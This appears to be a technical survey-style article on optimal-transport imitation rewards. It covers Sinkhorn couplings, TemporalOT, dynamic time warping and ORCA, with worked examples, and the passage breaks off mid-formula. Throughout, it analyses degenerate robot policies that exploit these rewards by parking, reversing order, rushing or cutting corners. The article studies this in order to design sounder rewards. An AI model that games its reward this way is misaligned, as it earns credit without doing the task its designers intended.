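# Optimal-transport rewards for imitation, and the policies that exploit them

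## How a transport plan becomes a reward

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm or a simulated walking figure, learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Engineers use it when showing a behaviour is easier than writing down a numerical reward for it. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the agent to reproduce the expert's action in each state the expert visited. This works well close to the demonstration, but small errors carry the agent into states the expert never visited, where it has no expert action to copy, and the errors compound.

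An alternative is to let the agent act, then score its whole trajectory by comparing it with the expert's. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher score, then adjusts the agent. Optimal transport is one way to make the comparison. It is the problem, posed by Gaspard Monge in 1781, of reshaping one heap of material into another with the least work. In imitation learning, the heaps are the sets of states that the agent and the expert visit, and the agent scores higher when its set takes less work to reshape into the expert's.

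In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Discounting shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. A critic is a learned estimate of the return that will follow a given action in a given state. Many algorithms improve the policy by shifting it towards actions for which this estimate is high.

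### Matching two trajectories

The agent's states are x_1, …, x_T and the expert's are y_1, …, y_T'. The ground cost C is a table whose entry C(t,j) measures how far x_t is from y_j. The coupling P, or transport plan, is a table of the same shape whose non-negative entry P(t,j) is the amount of x_t that goes to y_j. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, explain this using the traditional picture of an earth mover. Each agent state is a pile of dirt of mass 1/T, each expert state is a hole with room for 1/T', and the coupling lists how much dirt moves from each pile to each hole.

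The earth mover must use up all the dirt and fill every hole. In symbols, these are the marginal constraints:

Σ_j P(t,j) = 1/T for every t, and Σ_t P(t,j) = 1/T' for every j.

The two trajectories need not have the same length. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) shows a coupling between five agent states and four expert states, in which each row sums to 0.20 and each column to 0.25. No agent state has enough mass to fill an expert state on its own, so the plan has to split some states across several matches.

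The transport cost of a plan is Σ_t Σ_j C(t,j) P(t,j), the amount moved times the cost per unit, summed over all pairs. The optimal coupling minimizes this sum. If C is a true distance, the minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of states. Much of the literature also uses that name when C is not a distance.

Unlike simpler comparisons, transport measures how far the agent is from the expert. Suppose the expert is at position 2 on a line, one agent is at 1, and another is at 0. Neither agent shares a state with the expert, so a measure of pure overlap rates them equally badly. With squared distance as the ground cost, their transport costs are 1 and 4, and this difference can guide a learner toward the expert. Zhu and colleagues give this as the practical reason for using transport, since the agent and the expert often have few states in common early in training.

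### Reading a reward off the plan

The transport cost is one number for a whole episode, while most reinforcement learning algorithms expect a reward at every step. The per-step transport reward divides the number up by rows:

r_t = −Σ_j C(t,j) P(t,j)

Each step thus carries the cost of moving its own state's share of the mass. Adding the rewards over the episode puts the whole table back together:

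Σ_t r_t = −Σ_t Σ_j C(t,j) P(t,j) = −(transport cost)

The undiscounted return equals minus the transport cost, so a policy that maximises the return minimises the cost. Papagiannis and Li (2020) use this correspondence to justify their reward in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, but it is exact only without discounting. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, so a discounted learner minimises a version of the transport cost that weights early mismatches more than late ones.

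Take an expert that visits positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with squared distance as the ground cost. For an agent that visits the same positions in the same order, C looks like this:

| | Expert at 0 | Expert at 1 | Expert at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent at 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The optimal plan puts 1/3 on each diagonal entry and 0 everywhere else. Every product of cost and mass is then 0, so the transport cost and the reward at each step are also 0. Since no entry of C is negative, no trajectory can score higher.

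If an agent stands at position 1 for all three steps, every row of C is 1, 0, 1. The marginal constraints require a third of the total mass to go to each expert position, so the transport cost is (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1) = 2/3, whichever plan the solver returns.

The total reward is fixed, but its division among the steps depends on which optimal plan is used. If the plan sends the agent's first state to 0, its second to 1 and its third to 2, the rewards are −1/3, 0 and −1/3. If the plan spreads each state evenly, with 1/9 in every cell, the reward is −2/9 at each step. Both plans are optimal, and both sets of rewards sum to −2/3. The formula for r_t therefore determines the reward at each step only if the solver that computes P is also specified.

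An agent that visits 0, 1, 1 falls between these two cases, with a transport cost of 1/3. The plan must match its two visits to position 1 with the expert's 1 and 2, and if it splits each visit evenly between the two, each earns −1/6. In the perfect episode, the same visit to position 1 on the second step earned 0. The agent had behaved identically up to that point, so the difference in reward comes from its third step. Papagiannis and Li warn that this dependence on the whole trajectory can make the return hard to maximise.

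### The computation, in order

A typical implementation runs through six steps.

1. An encoder turns every state or camera image, the agent's and the expert's, into a vector, its embedding.
2. The program fills in C by comparing the vectors. A common choice is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.
3. The Sinkhorn algorithm computes the coupling P.
4. The program multiplies C and P entry by entry, adds up each row and changes the sign, which gives one reward per step.
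5. It writes these rewards into the stored record of the episode. Practitioners call this relabelling.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy from the relabelled record, and the agent goes out to collect another episode.

The third step, finding the exact optimal coupling, is a linear programming problem, and the work grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of states. Practitioners avoid this by adding entropic smoothing, a term of weight ε that favours plans with widely spread mass and makes the problem much faster to solve. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts from the table exp(−C(t,j)/ε), whose entries are large where C(t,j) is small. It rescales each row to sum to 1/T, then each column to sum to 1/T', which disturbs the row sums, so it repeats the two operations until both sets of sums are close enough. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of cells. For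 the agent that stands at 1, a single pass suffices because the rows are identical, and the rescaling leaves 1/9 in every cell for any value of ε. In most cases smoothing also leaves some mass on matches with large C(t,j), so even the perfect agent's rewards are below zero.

Computing the rewards takes little time. In *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023) labeled a million transitions in about one minute, while training a policy on the labeled data took about 20 minutes.

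Every later step in computing the reward depends on the encoder. If the encoder changes during training, the same trajectory can receive different rewards at different times. *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) trains the encoder along with the policy but computes rewards from a separate copy, which it refreshes every 20,000 steps. The follow-up, *Teach a Robot to FISH* (Haldar, Pari and colleagues, 2023), freezes the encoder and reports that this makes training more stable and improves performance.

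### Where the method came from

"Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning" (Dadashi et al.) is one of four papers that set the pattern. It matches each agent state, as soon as it occurs, to the nearest demonstration state with capacity left, rather than solving the transport problem. This gives an upper bound on the true transport cost and allows a reward during the episode. Each state includes the action taken, so a match depends on what the agent did as well as where it was. The method trained Humanoid, a simulated human body, to run using a single demonstration.

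Papagiannis and Li objected that the error of the greedy plan is hard to quantify. Their method, Sinkhorn Imitation Learning, computes a smoothed coupling over the whole trajectory once it is complete. They also learn the ground cost by training a network's embedding to increase the agent's transport cost while training the policy to reduce it. They confusingly call this network a critic, although it computes the cost between two states and does not estimate any return.

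Regularized Optimal Transport, a 2022 system by Haldar and colleagues, combined smoothed transport rewards with a policy that starts as a clone of the expert. On 14 tasks with a real robot arm, with one demonstration and an hour of practice per task, it succeeded in 90.1% of trials on average, compared with 36.1% for cloning alone. But in the FISH experiments, which placed objects in positions that no demonstration had shown, it failed every trial on five of nine tasks. FISH, which also uses transport rewards, succeeded in at least 80% of trials on each of the nine, so these failures are not evidence against transport rewards in general.

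Luo and colleagues removed the need for the agent to practise in the environment. Their method, Optimal Transport Reward labelling, adds transport rewards to a fixed set of trajectories that have none, then trains a policy using only that stored data. On standard simulated benchmarks, one demonstration was enough to match training on the true rewards.

Later papers have mostly treated the per-step formula as a baseline that needs fixing. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) both start from the problem that the formula ignores the order of states. The approach is still in use. For example, *FOCUS* (2026) applies transport to imitation from observations, and *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) applies it to rewards computed online.

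### Two meanings of "regularised"

The word "regularised" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In the name Regularized Optimal Transport, it refers to a behaviour-cloning loss added to the policy's objective, which penalises the policy for departing from the expert's actions in the expert's states. Readers who know transport theory will instead take it to mean entropic smoothing, the term of weight ε that spreads out the coupling. The method also smooths the coupling, so it is regularised in both senses.

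Changing ε changes P, and therefore the reward a given trajectory earns. The weight of the cloning loss affects which policies the learner is likely to reach, but doesn't change a given trajectory's reward as long as the encoder stays the same. A cloning loss may therefore keep the agent away from an unwanted trajectory that scores too well, without correcting its score.

Reinforcement learning has another entropy term, which rewards a policy for choosing its actions at random. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this term from the entropy of the coupling, which matters when comparing formulas.

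### Degenerate policies and failed learners

A degenerate policy earns at least as much reward as faithful imitation without doing what the expert did. A hand-built example can prove that such a policy exists, but only a training run can show that agents find it.

With an exact coupling, a ground cost that is never negative and no discounting, a perfect copy of the expert earns 0, the maximum reward. A degenerate policy can tie with that copy but cannot beat it. It can beat faithful imitation only under changes such as smoothing, discounting or a further transformation of the reward, or when a perfect copy is impossible. For instance, the robot may start somewhere the expert did not, so that even the best available imitation earns less than 0.

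Researchers usually notice trouble when the trained policy has a low success rate, but they cannot tell from that rate alone whether the reward gives the wrong behaviour a high score or the learner failed to optimise a sound reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) make this point about learned rewards in general in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They propose comparing reward functions directly, without training a policy.

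*Watch and Match* contains a likely case of each. In a navigation task, Haldar and colleagues took a cloned policy that came close to the demonstration and trained it further on transport rewards, and it got worse. They attribute this to the critic, which starts from random values and guides the policy so poorly at first that the policy loses what it learned from cloning before the critic has learned anything. When they added the cloning loss, the agent solved the task with the same kind of reward, so the failure seems to have come from the learner. On their hardest peg-insertion task, where success dropped sharply, the problem may instead be the reward. They suggest that the camera image barely distinguishes a peg in the box from a peg behind it, though they did not test this. If they are right, the reward is almost as high for missing the box as for hitting it, and a better learner would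 not help.

The experiments of Fu and colleagues on Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, show that success rates can mislead about whether a reward favours the right behaviour. One of their comparison agents trained on the true task reward, which is 1 when the agent solves the task and 0 otherwise. That reward is correct, but it is almost always zero, so it gives the agent little to learn from. The agent's success rate was 0% on four of the nine tasks, including Basketball, where their own transport method reached 94.4%. On Door-lock, however, the true reward led to 86.2% success, and the two versions of the ordinary transport reward to about 3%. Since the task could be learned, the transport reward is suspect, but these results don't prove that it favours the wrong behaviour. A reward can rank finished trajectories correctly and still be hard to optimise.

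A more direct check is to score both the trained agent's trajectory and a faithful imitation from the same starting point, using the learner's encoder, smoothing and discount. This is easy with transport rewards, which need only a trajectory and a demonstration. If the faithful imitation scores higher, the learner failed to find a trajectory with a higher reward. Otherwise, the agent has found a degenerate policy. On the line with positions 0, 1 and 2, without discounting, an agent that learns to stand at 1 earns −2/3, while a copy of the expert would earn 0, so the problem is in the learner. An agent that learns to visit 2, 1, 0 also earns 0, because the coupling ignores order, so improving the learner would not give it a reason to reverse direction.

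## Which matches are allowed, and what each rule lets through

The marginal constraints fix how much of each state the coupling must match, but they don't restrict when the matched states occur. Other methods may drop one of the constraints, soften it, or forbid matches between states far apart in time. Each rule penalizes the agent for some kinds of failure but not others, as small examples show.

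### Nearest-neighbour matching

Suppose that each row of P must sum to 1/T but the columns may sum to anything. The cheapest plan then sends every agent state to the expert state nearest to it, and the transport cost is the agent's average distance from the demonstration:

cost = (1/T) Σ_t min_j C(t,j)

The agent is penalized for leaving the expert's path. If the expert visits 0, 1 and 2 and one of the agent's three steps takes it to position 5, that step adds 9/3 = 3 to the penalty. But the agent isn't penalized for missing part of the path, since no expert state has to receive any mass. It can therefore park, which means staying at one expert state for the whole episode, without any penalty. The starting state is the easiest place to park because the agent is already there.

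A robot arm that parks at the expert's starting position incurs no penalty, the same as a perfect copy of the expert. In practice, parking would usually score better than attempting the task, because an arm that attempts it drifts a few millimetres from the demonstrated path and is penalised for each deviation.

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, trained agents on this reward in nine Meta-world tasks, with two demonstrations per task and no stored experience to learn from. The success rate was zero on every task, compared with an average of about 44% with both marginal constraints. They do not describe what the failed agents did, so the experiment does not prove that the agents parked. But they suspect that rewards that ignore timing have a closely related weakness and can give high credit to states that resemble an expert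 state from the wrong stage of the task, such as the initial state.

They conclude that an agent learning online needs a reward that respects the order of states, but nearly all of the improvement over nearest-neighbour matching in their results came with the column constraint. The ordinary transport reward has this constraint and ignores order as completely as the nearest-neighbour reward does, yet it averaged 44%. Pairing the agent's states with the expert's step by step, which enforces order strictly, raised the average only to 46%, or 49% after they smoothed the rewards over time.

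The results were very different in offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed set of stored trajectories. On six maze-navigation datasets, the nearest-neighbour reward had the highest total score of the four rewards that Dong and colleagues tested, with 404 against 385 for ordinary transport. On nine locomotion datasets with a well-tuned learner, all four totals were between 752 and 759. An offline learner stays close to the behaviour in its data, which may give it little opportunity to park.

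### Both marginal constraints

Restoring the column constraint raises the transport cost of parking, because every expert state must receive its 1/T' of the mass, however far away the agent is. The table gives the total transport cost of five trajectories in the running example, where the expert visits 0, 1, 2 and the ground cost is squared distance. The last column uses step-by-step matching, which pairs each agent state only with the expert state at the same step.

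| Agent's trajectory | Nearest neighbour | Both marginals | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 8/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Parking at the start has a transport cost of 5/3 under both marginals, because the plan must move a third of the mass one unit and another third two units. The trajectory 0, 0, 1 follows the expert's route one step late, but its cost is 2/3, the same as parking in the middle, so a learner gets no more reward for slow progress than for waiting halfway.

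Suppose that the two trajectories both have length T and that C is zero for identical states and positive otherwise. Then the total cost is zero exactly when the agent visits the same states as the expert, each the same number of times, in any order. This is why 0, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 0 tie. If the total cost is zero, the plan can put mass only on pairs of identical states. When the agent visits a state n times and the expert visits it m times, all of the agent's mass there, n/T, must go to the expert's visits to that state. Those visits must receive m/T in total and can take mass from nowhere else, so n = m. Conversely, if the visit counts match, the plan can pair identical states regardless of when they occur, so the total cost is zero.

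How much harm ignoring order does depends on how the agent can move. If it must start at 0 and can move at most one unit per step, the only three-step trajectory with zero cost is 0, 1, 2, so ignoring order does no harm. It becomes a problem when the agent can visit the same states by another route. Fu and colleagues give the example of an expert that waits in one state and then moves to a second. An agent that moves at once and then comes back makes the same visits, so it scores perfectly but ends in the wrong state. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* uses a loop on a grid, where an agent that goes round counter-clockwise earns as much reward as one that follows the expert clockwise.

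Both of these examples are constructed, and there is less evidence from trained agents. The second paper shows a transport plan from training on Stick-push, a Meta-world task in which the arm must pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. The plan matched late demonstration frames to early agent frames. So plans do match frames out of order in practice, but this is not evidence that an agent learned to do the task backwards.

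Ignoring order also has advantages. *FOCUS* gives the freedom from strict point-by-point alignment as a reason to match distributions. Consider a walking robot whose legs alternate between positions 0 and 1. If the expert's sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and the agent's is 1, 0, 1, 0, the agent walks just as well, half a stride out of phase. Optimal transport gives a distance of 0 between the two sequences, while step-by-step matching gives 1, the same as if the agent had got every step wrong.

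Zhu and colleagues describe a method that matches pairs of consecutive states instead of single states, which recovers some of the order without restricting the plan. The walk 2, 1, 0 contains the pairs (2,1) and (1,0), while the expert's contains (0,1) and (1,2). If the cost between two pairs is the sum of the two squared distances, the minimum matching cost is now 2 instead of 0. Matching pairs still misses some changes in order. Suppose the expert leaves its home position H to fetch part A, returns, fetches part B and returns again, giving the sequence H, A, H, B, H. An agent that fetches B first makes the same four moves in a different order, so its matching cost is 0.

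### The expert's timing

Each expert state can receive only a fixed amount of mass, so the marginal constraints also enforce how long the agent spends in each place. Suppose the expert waits at A for three steps and then moves to the goal, B, so its trajectory is A, A, A, B. Let d be the ground cost between A and B.

An agent that goes to B immediately, A, B, B, B, solves the task two steps early. It has 3/4 of its mass at B, where the expert has only 1/4, so half of the mass must move and the transport cost is d/2. An agent that never leaves A has only 1/4 too much mass there, so its transport cost is d/4 and it gets a higher reward than the agent that finished two steps early. Even finishing one step early, A, A, B, B, has a transport cost of d/4, the same as never finishing.

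A perfect copy still gets a reward of 0, but a learner that has reached the goal without yet finding the exact timing can raise its reward by giving up the goal. Step-by-step matching gives the same costs for all of these trajectories, so enforcing order doesn't solve the problem.

In general, if the expert spends k of its T steps at B and the agent spends m, with the remaining steps at A, the cost is d|m − k|/T. Never reaching B costs dk/T, so an agent that reaches B scores lower than one that never does whenever m is greater than 2k. This can't happen if the demonstration spends at least half of its steps at B, since m cannot exceed T, but then a smaller share of the mass is on the steps that show how the expert got there.

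Whether the penalty for finishing early is a flaw depends on the task. If the expert waits at A for no reason, the reward penalises a better policy. If the expert is holding two parts together while glue sets, an agent that leaves early has failed and should be penalised.

### Leaving states unmatched

The designer may not want a complete match, for example when the demonstration includes a fumble or starts somewhere the agent cannot go. Zhu and colleagues describe two ways to relax the constraints for such cases.

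Partial transport moves only a chosen mass M < 1. Rows and columns of the plan may then sum to less than 1/T and 1/T', and the solver picks the matches that add up to M with the lowest total transport cost. In the running example with M = 2/3, the trajectory 0, 0, 1 has zero transport cost. The plan matches one visit to 0 and the visit to 1, and it leaves out the expert's final state, which may be the task's goal. It also leaves out a third of the agent's trajectory, so 0, 1, 100 has zero cost too. Once an agent has reproduced a fraction M of the demonstration, in any order, it can spend the rest of the episode anywhere without raising the cost.

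Unbalanced transport lets the plan match more or less of each state than the constraints require, but adds a penalty for doing so. A common version minimises

Σ C(t,j) P(t,j) + λ₁ KL(row sums ‖ 1/T) + λ₂ KL(column sums ‖ 1/T')

where KL is the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the sums depart from the required values. If the plan sends nothing to an expert state, that state adds exactly λ₂/T' to the total. This is a fixed price, the same for an expert state one unit away as for one a thousand units away. The total can never exceed λ₁ + λ₂, which is the price of moving nothing at all. Far from the demonstration, moving closer barely changes the total, and the method loses much of transport's advantage over measures of pure overlap.

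Using the ordinary per-step formula with an unbalanced plan creates a worse problem, because the formula adds up C(t,j) P(t,j) and omits the penalties. With a single agent state and a single expert state a cost C apart, the best plan moves exp(−C/(λ₁ + λ₂)) of the mass, so the reward is −C exp(−C/(λ₁ + λ₂)). This reward is lowest when C equals λ₁ + λ₂ and rises back towards 0 as the agent moves further away. An agent could therefore earn almost the maximum reward of 0 by moving so far from the expert that the plan matches almost none of the mass. No experiment described here tests whether agents learn to do this.

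Aligned Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport, another method in the survey, lets the agent skip only the start of the demonstration. It finds the part of the demonstration that best matches the agent's starting point and counts the cost of matches from there onwards, so an agent that starts halfway along is not penalized for missing the first half. But the coupling still assigns mass to the earlier expert states, and any share of an agent state's mass matched to them adds nothing to the counted cost.

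### TemporalOT

Fu and colleagues designed TemporalOT to take account of order while keeping both marginal constraints. It changes the ordinary calculation in two places.

First, it compares short windows of states instead of single states:

Ĉ(t,j) = (1/k_c) Σ_h C(t+h, j+h), for h from 0 to k_c − 1

The experiments use windows of three states, but a window of two is enough to show the effect. When the agent that walks 2, 1, 0 reaches position 1, its state matches the expert's visit to 1 exactly, but its next state is 0 and the expert's is 2. The cost of the match is therefore (0 + 4)/2 = 2 instead of 0.

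Second, TemporalOT applies a band mask, which allows agent state t to match expert state j only if |t − j| is at most k_m. The experiments use k_m = 10 in episodes of 125 or 175 steps. In the running example, without the windowed cost, the reversed walk has a transport cost of 8/3 at k_m = 0, which is step-by-step matching. The cost falls to 2 at k_m = 1 and to 0 at k_m = 2, because the band then covers the whole table. The mask prevents large changes of order, and the windowed cost is meant to penalize small ones.

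The constraints must apply to the masked plan. In the main text, Fu and colleagues write them for the whole plan but count the cost only inside the band. Taken literally, this would let a solver satisfy the constraints by placing mass outside the band, where it adds nothing to the cost. The derivation in their appendix puts the constraints on the masked plan, which prevents this.

The band makes sense only if the agent and the expert move at about the same speed. If the expert grasps a ball at step 50 and the agent does so at step 80, the pair falls outside the band and cannot be matched. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and tested it by speeding up the demonstrations, keeping only every second, third or fourth frame. On the Basketball task, success fell from 94.4% to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8%, respectively. Dropping frames also removes information about the motion, which they suspect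 explains much of the fall. They also tried centring the band on the expert state that best matches the agent's current one, looking no further ahead than step t, and this performed slightly better than the fixed band.

The main TemporalOT experiment covered nine Meta-world tasks. The agent had two demonstration videos, the goal moved to a new position in each episode, and an episode counted as a success only if it ended with the task solved. Over five training runs per task, TemporalOT succeeded in 61.1% of test episodes on average. Two versions of ordinary transport with different discount factors succeeded in 27.8% and 35.5%.

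TemporalOT did not score highest on every task. On Push it reached 8.4%, behind 14.2% for one of the ordinary versions and 17.2% for a method that adjusts the discount factor during training. It beat the other imitation methods with 33.4% on Door-lock and 55.2% on Window-open, but the agent trained on the true task reward reached over 85% on both.

Later comparisons found much smaller gains. On the same nine tasks, Dong and colleagues measured an average of 44% for ordinary transport and 50% for TemporalOT. On Door-lock, Fu and colleagues had measured about 3% for ordinary transport, but it averaged 44% in Dong and colleagues' runs, with wide variation, so the matching rule alone cannot explain the earlier failure.

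*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* reports that TemporalOT had no advantage over ordinary transport when the demonstrations ran at the agent's own speed. Across ten Meta-world tasks, ordinary transport averaged 0.47 and TemporalOT 0.43, where the expert scores 1. Both versions used the windowed cost, so the comparison isolates the effect of the band mask. Much of TemporalOT's lead of more than 25 points in the original experiment probably came from the windowed cost or implementation details.

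Order seems to matter more with several demonstrations. Dong and colleagues trained offline agents with 1, 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations, rewarding each trajectory using whichever demonstration gave it the highest return. As the number of demonstrations grew, scores fell for nearest-neighbour matching and ordinary transport, but held up for TemporalOT and step-by-step matching. The researchers suggest that with many demonstrations, an agent state is likely to resemble some expert state from the wrong stage of the task.

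TemporalOT keeps both marginal constraints, so it has the same problem with timing. If the ground cost compares single states, then in the example where the expert's trajectory is A, A, A, B, finishing two steps early still has a transport cost of d/2 and never finishing still has a cost of d/4, whatever the width of the band. The misaligned-video paper gives a larger counterexample on a grid, where the demonstration jumps several cells between frames but the agent can move only one cell at a time. An agent that spends two steps at each early subgoal and runs out of time before the later ones scores higher than an agent that makes steady progress and completes the task.

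The researchers saw similar behaviour in training. They gave an agent a door-opening demonstration that sped up once the gripper held the handle. The agent trained on TemporalOT rewards moved too slowly to open the door before the episode ended.

### Time warping

Dynamic time warping, a 1978 method from speech recognition, does not require equal shares. It pairs the agent's first state with the expert's first and the agent's last with the expert's last. In between, the pairing may pause on a state but never go backwards. If the expert follows A, A, A, B, an agent that reaches B early can have a total ground cost of zero, while one that never reaches B has a total of d. But stalling can also keep the total low. Suppose the demonstration shows positions 0, 1 and 5, the ground cost is distance, and the agent moves at most one unit per step. Walking the whole way gives a total of 4, because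 positions 2, 3 and 4 are not in the demonstration. Waiting at 1 until the end also gives 4, all from the last step. If the final position is 7 instead, waiting gives 6 and walking gives 9. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* gives a similar counterexample and reports a trained agent that got stuck partway through the Lever-pull task.

### ORCA

The same paper proposes ordered coverage alignment, or ORCA, which does without a coupling. It keeps a running score of how much of the demonstration the agent has covered in the right order. The first step is to turn each distance into a closeness between 0 and 1:

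q(t,j) = exp(−λ C(t,j))

The closeness is 1 when the agent is exactly at expert state j, and λ, which is 1 in the experiments, controls how fast it falls with distance. The coverage K(t,j) then measures how well the agent has visited the first j expert states, in order, by step t:

K(t,j) = max{ K(t−1,j), K(t,j−1) × q(t,j) }, with K(t,0) = 1 and K(0,j) = 0 for j ≥ 1

The first term preserves coverage that the agent has already earned. The second adds coverage for state j, but scales it by the coverage of everything before j, so reaching the third state is worth little if the agent missed the second. The reward at step t is

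r_t = K(t,T'−1) × q(t,T')

This reward multiplies coverage of all earlier states by the agent's current closeness to the last one. Using K(t,T') as the reward would be simpler, but coverage never falls, so an agent could reach the goal, leave, and keep receiving reward.

In the running example, with λ = 1, the total reward is 1.37 for 0, 1, 2 and 0.15 for 2, 1, 0, so ORCA detects the reversal. Parking at the start earns 0.02, but parking in the middle earns 0.41, still slightly more than the 0.38 for the slow but correct 0, 0, 1.

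ORCA also reverses the ranking in the timing example. Suppose the expert's trajectory is A, A, A, B, and let p = exp(−λd) be the closeness between A and B. An agent that never leaves A earns 4p, a perfect copy earns 1 + 3p, and an agent that finishes two steps early earns 3 + p. The early agent earns the most because one visit to A covers all three of the expert's visits, and every extra step at B earns the full reward. This ranking suits tasks where sooner is better, but when the task requires waiting, as with the glue, leaving early is a degenerate policy that scores higher than a perfect copy.

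The main test used demonstrations with distorted timing, in which the first fifth ran at the original speed and the rest ran five to ten times faster. On ten Meta-world tasks, ORCA averaged 0.50 of the expert's return, against 0.11 for TemporalOT and 0.04 for ordinary transport. A simple hand-written rule, which moves on to the next demonstration frame whenever the agent comes close enough to the current one, scored 0.16, more than either transport reward. The return counts the steps an agent spends with the task solved, so it favours agents that finish early, as ORCA does. That is reasonable for these tasks, but it would not reveal whether an agent had rushed a stage whose length mattered.

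In a second test, a simulated human body had to stay standing while moving its arms into one of four poses. Each demonstration was ten frames interpolated between the starting and final poses, and the unstable body could not follow them at the same pace. ORCA's average return was 43.3, against 6.55 for TemporalOT and, in the paper's full results, 14.67 for ordinary transport. ORCA's return was therefore about three times that of the better transport reward. The paper reports a 6.6-fold improvement over the best method that matches individual frames, but that figure is based on the comparison with TemporalOT.

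In another experiment on three Meta-world tasks, the researchers sped up or slowed down random segments of the demonstrations. TemporalOT's returns dropped sharply at every level of distortion. ORCA's held up better, although slowing the demonstrations hurt it more than speeding them up.

The paper proves that ORCA rewards order and coverage, but only by comparing trajectories that are otherwise identical. One result is that an agent earns more at a given step if it covered the previous subgoal first. The other is that it earns more by moving towards the next subgoal than by waiting at the current one. Neither result compares a slow agent that covers every subgoal with a fast one that doesn't.

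Cutting the corner can earn more reward than visiting every subgoal. Suppose the last frame looks unlike any other, so the reward stays close to zero until the agent arrives. In an episode of 100 steps, an agent that visits every subgoal and arrives at step 50 collects about 50. Another agent skips a subgoal but passes near enough to keep a coverage of 0.9. It arrives at step 30 and collects about 0.9 × 70 = 63.

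On Stick-push with normally timed demonstrations, agents trained only on ORCA rewards pushed at the bottle without picking up the stick, and their return was 0. The arm starts near the stick, so they could earn partial coverage of the early frames without grasping it. The researchers call this a local minimum, a policy that small changes could not improve. They do not report whether picking up the stick would have earned a higher ORCA return, so the failure could come from the reward or the learner.

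Their remedy is to train on TemporalOT rewards for the first half of the training steps and then switch to ORCA. The equal shares that make TemporalOT slow also push the agent to spend time on every subgoal, including the stick. With normally timed demonstrations, this pretraining raised ORCA's average return from 0.33 to 0.57, and its return on Stick-push from 0 to 0.48. With distorted timing, the Meta-world average barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.50. On the simulated human body, pretraining lowered the average from 62.9 to 43.3, because TemporalOT had taught the agent almost nothing in its half of the training. Like a cloning loss, pretraining doesn't change the scores, so if the shortcut does earn more, further training could still lead the agent back to it.

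## Entropic smoothing and the pull towards the average state

With an exact coupling, a perfect copy of the expert earns 0, the highest possible score. Most published methods compute a smoothed coupling instead, which lets some trajectories score higher than a perfect copy. With enough smoothing, the best-scoring agent stands still in the middle of the expert's path. The amount of smoothing needed depends on ε, the size of the ground costs, and whether the score includes the smoothing term itself.

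### The smoothed problem

The smoothed coupling satisfies both marginal constraints and minimises

Σ C(t,j) P(t,j) + ε KL(P ‖ U)

where U is the uniform coupling, with 1/(T T') in every cell. The KL term is Σ P(t,j) log(T T' P(t,j)). It is zero when P is uniform and grows as P concentrates on fewer matches. *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models* (2026) defines the problem in this way, while *FOCUS* uses the term ε Σ P(t,j) (log P(t,j) − 1). Once the marginal constraints hold, the two terms differ by a constant that depends only on T and T', so they give the same coupling.

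The solution always has the form P(t,j) = u_t K(t,j) v_j, where K(t,j) = exp(−C(t,j)/ε). In these terms, the Sinkhorn algorithm starts with every v_j equal to 1 and repeats two updates:

u_t ← (1/T) / Σ_j K(t,j) v_j

v_j ← (1/T') / Σ_t u_t K(t,j)

The update of u rescales the rows, the update of v rescales the columns, and the two together make one round.

Entropic smoothing makes optimal transport faster to compute. In *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences*, Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi (2017) give two more reasons to use it: exact transport is unstable and lacks smooth gradients. To see the instability, suppose the expert visits 0 and 3, the agent's two states are both very close to 1, and the ground cost is squared distance. The exact plan sends the slightly lower state to 0 and the slightly higher one to 3, so they earn about −0.5 and −2. If a tiny movement reverses the order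 of the two states, their rewards swap too. A smoothed plan splits each state's mass almost evenly between 0 and 3, so each state earns about −1.25 before and after the swap. The smoothed reward also has gradients everywhere, which matters for methods like *FOCUS* that differentiate the reward through a simulator.

The effect of ε depends on the scale of the costs in C. Changing the units of position from metres to centimetres makes every squared distance 10,000 times larger, so an ε of 1 that blurred the whole plan in metres has almost no effect in centimetres. Zhu and colleagues list poorly scaled smoothing among the modelling choices that determine whether a transport method works.

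Smoothing raises the transport cost by at most ε log n when each side has n points, as Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*. They use smoothed transport to assign credit to parts of a language model's answer, and they check that this error is smaller than the differences they want to detect. The same check would suit imitation rewards, because smoothing can reverse the order of two T-step trajectories whose exact costs differ by less than ε log T.

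### From perfect copy to standing still

As ε grows without limit, the coupling becomes uniform, and each step's reward becomes −1/T times the average ground cost from x_t to all the expert's states. With squared distance, this is

r_t = −(1/T) (‖x_t − ȳ‖² + V)

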